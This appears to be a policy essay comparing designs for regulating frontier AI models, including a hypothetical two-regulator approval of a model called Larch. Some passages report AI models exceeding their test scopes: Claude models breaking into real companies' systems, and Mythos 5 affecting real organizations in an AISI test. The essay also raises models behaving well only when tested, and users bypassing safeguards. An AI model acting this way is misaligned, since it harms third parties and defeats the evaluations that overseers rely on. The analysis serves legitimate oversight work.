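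A single body would still face pressure if a few large developers supplied most of its budget. Thomas would raise the money through a levy on companies that sell computing power. They would pass the cost on to all their customers, so no one developer would have much influence. Because there are only about five frontier developers, the Institute for Security and Technology raises the simpler option of having the government test all their models itself instead of building a private industry to do it.

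Nguyen and colleagues also want evaluators to have guaranteed access to internal models. Today a developer can choose which models to share and attach a confidentiality agreement each time. A multi-year funding agreement that includes access would prevent a developer from withdrawing the funding or the access after an unfavourable result.

Separate funding and staff would make the test results more trustworthy but would not create a second approval. A government that adopted all three parts could still let the developer ignore the results, or it could make passing the tests a condition of sale.

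### ControlAI: separate licences from one regulator

In *A Narrow Path* (2024), ControlAI, a campaign group that wants governments to prevent the development of superintelligence, proposed a separate licence for applications. A developer would need one licence to train a powerful model. A company would need another to use an approved model in a new application if the application involved major changes to the model's abilities. Large data centres would also need a licence.

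A model that can only answer questions might pass a single test before release, and another company might then connect it to tools that let it move money or run laboratory equipment. The second licence, for applications, would bring this more capable product back to the regulator.

The plan requires more than one approval, but one national regulator would issue all the licences. That avoids disputes over which body is responsible for a danger. However, when reviewing an application, the regulator would have to be willing to question its own earlier decision about the model.

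### Congress, the White House and the states

The June draft law was the Great American AI Act, by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. On 23 July, Obernolte introduced part of it as a separate bill, H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Trahan was among the bill's first cosponsors.

According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the FRONTIER Act would set national standards for transparency, independent audits, incident reporting and assessments of catastrophic risk. The largest developers would face the most requirements. The government and the public can learn what a developer is doing through such requirements, but meeting them is not the same as receiving a permit to sell.

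In August, one member urged the committee to take up the FRONTIER Act in September and add rules on containment, which means keeping a model inside the systems where its developer runs it (Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Eleven AI bills cleared committees over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Also in September, Republican senators blocked attempts to speed up two AI safety bills. Any bill not passed by early January will lapse.

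The Democrats will then control both chambers. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the form of their AI legislation is still unclear. Some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a special AI committee in the House because it would take work away from their own committees. Such disputes can also affect which agency regulates AI, since a committee that oversees the Commerce Department has a reason to prefer a law that gives Commerce that role.

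The White House has meanwhile chosen a voluntary arrangement. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed an accord on frontier safety. The companies promised to hire outside auditors and have an independent committee review the auditors' findings (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The accord adds a second reviewer, but the companies still decide what to release. At the signing, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

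(On the same day Trump ordered the government to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). CAISI has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.)

In September, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, that set up state systems for certifying independent AI evaluators and registering AI auditors. Under these laws, the state will judge who is qualified to examine a model, but it won't decide whether the model can be sold. Another new law addresses a consumer harm directly by requiring companies that offer companion chatbots to have procedures for users in crisis, provide parental controls and undergo outside audits of child safety.

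### The European Union: one authority for models, others for products

Under the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, the European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, and national authorities supervise most of the products and services that use them.

Under the EU AI Act, a developer can release a model without the AI Office's permission. But if training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, the Act presumes the model poses a systemic risk. The developer must then notify the Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. These duties took effect in August 2025.

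The Commission's enforcement powers followed in August 2026. It can demand documents and run its own tests, and it can require a developer to reduce a serious risk, restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of a developer's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office therefore has a power that CAISI lacks, but can use it only when a model is on the market or about to be.

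The rules for products are stricter before sale, but they are less settled. A company that sells a high-risk system, such as software for screening job applicants, must first show that the system meets the Act's requirements. Often the company does the assessment itself. Some products, including many medical devices, need a certificate from an outside body, which is often a private company. The main high-risk rules were due to take effect in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, in some cases until August 2028.

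National governments are still adding their own rules. In September 2026, Italy issued a decree to implement the Act's liability provisions, according to Buza and Yönt Gökcen (2026) in *Global Digital Policy Roundup*.

Suppose a company builds a diagnostic device on another developer's frontier model. The company might need a certificate before selling the device, and national authorities could later withdraw it if it proved dangerous. The AI Office could separately stop the device by making the developer withdraw the model. But neither public authority would have had to approve the device before it went on sale.

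Under the Act, if a national authority needs information about a model to understand a faulty product and cannot get it from the developer, it can ask the AI Office. The Office must supply what it considers relevant within 30 days. The CPUC had no such right in 2023, when it was waiting for the Cruise video that the DMV already had. Thirty days would be slow after a serious accident, but a duty to answer is better than relying on goodwill. When the same company makes both the model and the product, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, the AI Office can supervise the two together.

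### The Federal Trade Commission's investigation

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, is the closest thing the United States has to a market regulator for AI. It investigates companies whose practices may be unfair or deceptive, usually after their products go on sale, but it does not license models.

In October 2026 the FTC subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in an investigation of possible consumer protection violations. It demanded marketing materials, privacy policies, and documents on recent security incidents and the companies' safeguards, according to Lau and colleagues. Later that month it ordered Anthropic executives to testify. Anthropic had warned prospective investors that it would probably face more government scrutiny than its competitors.

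Marketing connects the two halves of the FTC's request, because a company's claim that its safeguards are strong may be deceptive if its own records show otherwise. A market regulator can therefore address a safety question even if it has no authority over safety. California's DMV did much the same when it punished Tesla for exaggerating what its driver-assistance software could do.

This approach works best against companies that overstate their safety. Anthropic warned investors in a filing that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A company that warns people openly is harder to accuse of deceiving them, even if its product is dangerous. The FTC can also call a practice unfair, but it would have to show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial harm that customers cannot reasonably avoid. It usually cannot fine a company for a first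 violation.

The investigation could still uncover facts a safety regulator would want, such as an incident that a company described differently in private than in public. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice chair of the White House's new AI task force, which is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of its launch in October. His two roles may help that information reach the rest of the government, but they also make the FTC less independent of the officials who set the president's AI policy.

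### Which designs require two approvals

The table compares the main designs as their authors or the law describe them.

| Design | Who tests? | Who decides on release? | What triggers a review? | Who can withdraw a model or product? | Who handles ordinary consumer harms? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI | Developer | Release of a top model | Developer | States and existing agencies |
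| Anthropic's framework | Developer, then an outside evaluator | Developer, unless an agency intervenes | Six-monthly report or riskier release | Agency, possibly through a court | States and existing agencies |
| Hassabis's standards body | Standards body and federal agencies | Standards body, after a voluntary stage | Benchmark scores, before release | No new power | Existing agencies |
| Thomas's self-regulator | Self-regulator | Self-regulator | Internal use or release | Government supervisor | Existing agencies |
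| ControlAI's licences | National regulator | National regulator | Training, or a major new application | National regulator | Existing agencies |
| EU rules for models | Developer, and the AI Office if it chooses | Developer | Size of the training run, or a suspected risk | AI Office | Mostly national authorities |
| EU rules for high-risk products | Seller or outside certifier | Seller, with a certificate where required | Sale of a high-risk product | National authorities | National authorities |

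None of these designs requires two public bodies to approve the same product. OpenAI's blueprint and the White House accord separate advice from decision, as does Anthropic's framework until the agency intervenes. Hassabis and Thomas would each require one approval, and ControlAI would have one regulator issue several. The EU comes closest, because separate public authorities can act against a model and against the product that contains it.

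Hassabis's plan would be the easiest to turn into two-regulator approval, because it already requires models to pass a test. Congress could add a commercial permit from the FTC or a new agency, which would decide who may buy the model and what protection customers get. The permitting agency would have to do more than confirm that the model had passed. It might limit sales of a model with strong hacking skills to vetted customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5, or refuse a companion chatbot for children that had passed every test for weapons and cyberattacks.

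## What is different about frontier models

Regulators of cars, drugs and banks can usually define what they are approving, and can stop its sale later. Both are harder with a frontier model. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines whether governments could approve frontier models the way the FDA approves drugs. It defines approval regulation as a system in which a company must test its product, and a regulator uses the results to decide whether the company may go ahead. Most of the doubts it raises apply even to a single approval, so they would also apply to a second regulator.

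Some lessons from drug regulation carry over. Drug companies run the tests the FDA wants because they can't sell a drug without them. They also try to keep the agency's trust, because their future profits depend on its approving their next drug. Frontier developers release new models every few months, so they would have a similar reason to keep a regulator's trust if it could refuse to approve a model. CAISI can't, so it has much less influence over developers.

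### A product that keeps changing

A drug is the same molecule in every batch, but a model is easier to alter. A customer can fine-tune it (train it further on a narrower set of examples) or connect it to software that lets it run commands and use other programs. Either change can make the model more dangerous, and Carpenter and Ezell point out that it is unclear when a modified model becomes a new product that needs its own approval.

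Changes to a model also make evidence about it harder to combine. Doctors learn a lot about a drug when thousands of patients take it, because they all take the same drug. But if a thousand companies each modify a model differently, a hospital may learn little about its version from a failure at a law firm.

The company that modifies a model often knows less about it than the developer does. A technical regulator would probably question the developer, while a commercial regulator would deal with the company selling the finished service. Each might assume that the other had examined the model and the service together. This problem is largely absent with robotaxis, because Waymo develops the driving system, runs the fleet and applies to both of California's agencies.

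Developers change their own products too. Anthropic added a new safeguard to Fable 5 within about three weeks of its release. That change made the model safer, and a regulator that required a full review of every update would have delayed it. The FDA partly solves this problem by letting the maker of an AI medical device submit a plan for future changes with its application, then make those changes without applying again. This works best when the maker can predict what the changes will do, which is difficult for a frontier model.

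### Danger before the first sale

A self-driving car can hit somebody before its maker has any customers, so California's DMV requires a permit for testing. Frontier models can also be dangerous before sale, but the danger begins inside the developer's computer systems, where outsiders can't see it.

In mid-July 2026 Anthropic used its most capable model only internally. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) concluded that some forms of misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) were more likely to cause a catastrophe through internal use than through customers' use. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had already run a pilot study of the same danger at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, published as its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

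Less serious harm has already happened without any customer's involvement. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four hacking tests in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems. The models' instructions described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's first search found three of the cases. It found the fourth while collecting records to share with METR, so the prospect of outside review helped to uncover it. A search of about 481 million records then found no others as serious.

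Government testing can cause the same problem. In a test by Britain's AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, it went beyond the test and affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately left internet access on, which it no longer does, and the model ran without the safeguards in Anthropic's public products. If two regulators each ran their own tests, such an accident could happen at either one.

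Theft is another danger. A thief who copies a model's weights can use the model immediately, even if the developer never meant to sell it, whereas few people would want to steal a drug that failed its trials.

A commercial permit would prevent none of this, because nobody has sold anything. If the safety approval also applied only at release, two-regulator approval would leave the most capable models with no regulator for months. The technical regulator's authority therefore has to start earlier, as the DMV's does.

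### Releases that nobody can reverse

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. America's CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute tested it that month and found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking, as Representative Ro Khanna (2026) noted in a letter to Commerce Secretary Lutnick. The finding did not cover how often those attempts would succeed. Because anyone can download the model's weights, neither government could have recalled it as it could a faulty car or drug.

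A commercial regulator could still bar American companies from selling services based on such a model. That would protect some consumers, but it would not stop a criminal from running the model on his own computers. A rule that applied only to sales would also not cover the original release, because Moonshot gave the weights away. California avoids a similar loophole by requiring a permit for free robotaxi rides as well as paid ones.

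Researchers can study open models, and small companies can run them cheaply. But the approval of an unsafe open model can't be undone, so a regulator needs stronger evidence of safety than it would for a closed model.

### What tests can establish

Drug regulators know most of the ways a drug can hurt people, such as liver damage, and large trials let them estimate how often such harm occurs. Nobody has comparable figures for the worst dangers of AI. Testers often rely on red-teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave, but they mainly look for problems they have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with regulators' stress tests of financial firms before the 2008 crash, which did not include a steep enough fall in house prices.

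Tests can also become too easy. Before Anthropic released Mythos 5, METR (2026) gave it 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. METR concluded that it would need more hard tasks to put an upper bound on the model's abilities. It still thought that Mythos 5 probably could not fully automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but based this judgment partly on past trends and information from Anthropic.

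Four months later METR published a more critical review of Anthropic's claim that the risk of a catastrophe from misalignment was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with the claim as a best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

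If a model is safe mostly because it can't do much damage, any approval body that relies on the same tests may keep getting reassuring results after the model's successor has become dangerous. The reviewers' evidence was limited to Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing.

METR had much better access for its next assessment, which covered the risks of AI systems automating AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was low, but thought Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold by mid-July. An approval system would turn that kind of disagreement into a legal question, because somebody would have to decide whether the model had crossed the threshold.

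### Too few testers

CAISI is the obvious candidate to become America's technical regulator, but its budget is very small. It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, put CAISI's funding for the 2026 fiscal year at about $15 million because it counted part of a temporary $10 million loan. The White House requested $27 million for 2027. IFP estimates that CAISI needs $84 million a year to do all the work the administration has given it.

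NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, which uses the centre's new initials, lists six teams that it describes as small. None was hiring at the end of September 2026. The page gives no staff total, but Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that the British institute had more than three times as many people as the centre. IFP estimates that a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads. At that rate, $15 million would pay for about 43 people and leave nothing for computing power.

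The United States had more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, as Carpenter and Ezell note. AI would need far fewer, because there are thousands of banks and only about five frontier developers. A few hundred good specialists might be enough. But a second regulator that also tested models would have to recruit from the same small group of experts, which might weaken the first regulator.

CAISI's leadership has been unstable too. Its director lost the job after four days in April, and the next resigned in July. ABC News reported in November that the centre still had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. Officials had also asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. Supporters hope this will bring the centre more influence and money, while critics fear political pressure on its findings.

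Transformer described CAISI's technical staff as among the best in Washington, but reported that their tests seemed to have little influence on the June decision to block Anthropic's models. More staff would not solve that problem unless the law also required someone to act on their findings.

### Two regulators reading the same evidence

If both regulators rely on the developer's tests, they will tend to make the same errors. For instance, a model may behave well only when it recognizes that it is being tested. If the tests don't reveal this, both regulators will probably approve the model.

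Carpenter and Ezell describe several other ways a regulator could be misled. It might see only some of a developer's tests, approve a model but never see a modified version, or not know that a laboratory exists. A second regulator helps in these cases only if it has a source of information that the first lacks.

The commercial regulator could get evidence from the market that doesn't depend on the developer's tests. Customers complain, banks notice new kinds of fraud, and companies report failures in their own systems. Most of this evidence appears only once people are using the model, so the regulator would have little of it on the day of the first sale. It therefore has a good reason to let the developer start with a small number of customers.

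### Why a commercial regulator could still help

A laboratory test can detect a model's ability to find software flaws, but the danger depends heavily on whether the user is a hospital's security team or a criminal, which the test can't predict. In medicine, doctors decide which patients get an approved drug, and insurers decide whether to pay for it. Carpenter and Ezell note that similar institutions for AI are still at an early stage. A commercial regulator could do part of what doctors and insurers do by deciding which customers may use which abilities.

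Some harms also depend on how many people use a model. A flaw in a bank's fraud-detection model hurts that bank's customers, but if most banks rely on the same model, the flaw could affect them all on the same day. The San Francisco power cut exposed a similar weakness in Waymo's shared pool of remote staff.

Price also affects whether a model is misused. Suppose a scam message earns its sender two cents on average. If using the model costs five cents per message, the scammer loses money. At half a cent, the scammer makes one and a half cents per message and has a reason to send millions. A capability test would not detect this difference, because the model's abilities are the same in both cases. Checking the identity of customers who use the model very heavily would probably be better than setting a minimum price, which honest customers would also have to pay.

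The commercial regulator can also loosen its limits gradually. Suppose a model seriously harms one user in 10,000. If 1,000 people use it, the regulator has only about a 10% chance of seeing a case. If 100,000 people use it, the regulator should see about ten, which is enough to investigate before the model reaches millions.

Gradual release is much less useful against catastrophes, since one customer who gets help making a virus is enough to cause one. The technical regulator has to deal with that danger before any customer gets access.

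The regulator also needs to see the evidence before it loosens a limit, because a company has little reason to hurry with further studies once it has full permission to sell. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of the drugs the FDA approved in 2008. The makers had agreed to carry out 85 further studies, and five years later they had fulfilled 26 of these commitments, or 31%.

A single regulator could set all these limits. The argument for a second one is that checking customers, investigating fraud and setting sales conditions require different skills from testing a model, and the few people who can test models already have enough work.

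### From training to general sale: an example

Suppose a developer is training a model called Larch in a country that requires two approvals. The model, the rules and the numbers are invented.

At fixed points during training, the developer runs a standard set of tests for hacking, biological weapons and independent AI research. Larch reaches the legal threshold for hacking, so the developer must notify both regulators within three days. A trigger based on capability covers a dangerous model even if it was cheap to train, and whatever the developer calls it. Tesla, by contrast, stayed outside California's self-driving rules because of how it classified its software. The drawback is that developers must test repeatedly, and a careless one might not notice that its model has reached the threshold. As a precaution, data centres must report very large training runs, and the technical regulator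 may test any resulting model.

Until the technical regulator approves wider internal use, only a team of 40 may work with Larch. The regulator checks how the developer protects the weights, contains the model and monitors what it does. This reduces the risk of theft or an accident before Larch is sold. But the developer loses several weeks in which Larch could have helped its researchers, and a foreign competitor may not face the same delay. The commercial regulator has no vote at this stage because there are no customers.

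When the developer wants to sell Larch, it submits one file to both regulators at the same time. The file contains the test results, the original records behind them, a list of incidents and the sales plan. Anything the developer later shows or tells one regulator goes into the file too. A shared file would have made it much harder for Cruise to give California's two agencies different, incomplete accounts.

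But regulators who share a file are also more likely to make the same mistakes. The technical regulator must therefore run some tests of its own, and the commercial regulator must question likely customers and fraud investigators. Each writes down a provisional view before it reads the other's. These steps take extra staff time. The file also becomes a target for spies, so the developer leaves the model weights out of it.

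Both regulators have 60 days to decide. The technical regulator approves Larch on day 45, but the commercial regulator is still undecided on day 60. Larch stays off the market, as a new British bank would in the same position. The head of the commercial regulator must publish the reasons for the delay within a week, and the developer can ask a court to order a decision. Keeping a model off the market until both regulators approve it prevents a dangerous one from going on sale just because the regulators are overworked, but it also lets an understaffed regulator hold back a safe one. Fees from developers could pay for more staff, though the regulators would then depend on the industry for money.

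During the review, an official notices that some teenagers in a trial talked to Larch through most of the night. The law lists the harms each regulator must examine, and this isn't among them. Every unlisted harm belongs to the technical regulator, because its authority begins before sale and covers free releases. It can transfer the problem to the commercial regulator only if that body accepts in writing. Neither can simply refer a complaint to the other, the way CPUC staff did with San Diego's trolley tracks. The disadvantage is that engineers may have to handle problems outside their expertise, such as teenagers' sleep, until a better-qualified body agrees to take them.

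On day 75 the commercial regulator approves Larch for sale in three stages.

| Stage | Who may use Larch | What the developer must provide before the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 organizations that the developer has checked, such as hospitals and power companies | Three months of incident reports, with serious problems fixed |
| 2 | Up to 100,000 customers with confirmed identities | Six months of figures on complaints, fraud and attempted misuse |
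| 3 | The general public, with extra limits for children and very heavy users | Regular reports |

The stages keep a mistaken approval from affecting millions of people at once. They also make most people wait for a useful product and give the first 200 organizations an advantage over their competitors. The commercial regulator has to choose those organizations by published criteria, or the list could become a way to reward political allies.

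During stage 2 the developer wants to let Larch run programs for days without supervision. Because this gives the model a new ability, the technical regulator must review the change before it takes effect and has two weeks to do so. Minor updates need only a notice. Repairs to safeguards can take effect immediately, as long as the developer reports them the same day. These rules stop an old approval from covering what is really a new product. They will slow some harmless improvements, and a developer might try to split a large change into several small ones.

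A month later, users begin sharing a way around Larch's safeguards against hacking. The commercial regulator learns of the problem first, from a bank, and suspends sales that evening. Either regulator can suspend sales without the other's agreement, so neither can excuse inaction by saying it was waiting for the other. The technical regulator can also stop internal use. But two bodies can now cut off a hospital's access by mistake or for political reasons. A suspension therefore ends after 14 days unless the regulator publishes its evidence, and the developer can appeal at any time.

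After the repair, the developer asks to publish Larch's weights free of charge. The earlier approvals don't cover this, because they relied on a regulator being able to suspend the model. Both regulators must make a new decision, and the technical regulator tests Larch with its safeguards removed, since some users will remove them. If Larch can still help an unskilled person carry out a serious attack, both regulators refuse. Refusing prevents a mistake that nobody could reverse. It also deprives researchers and small companies of a model they could have run themselves, and it achieves much less if a foreign model with the same abilities is already free to download.
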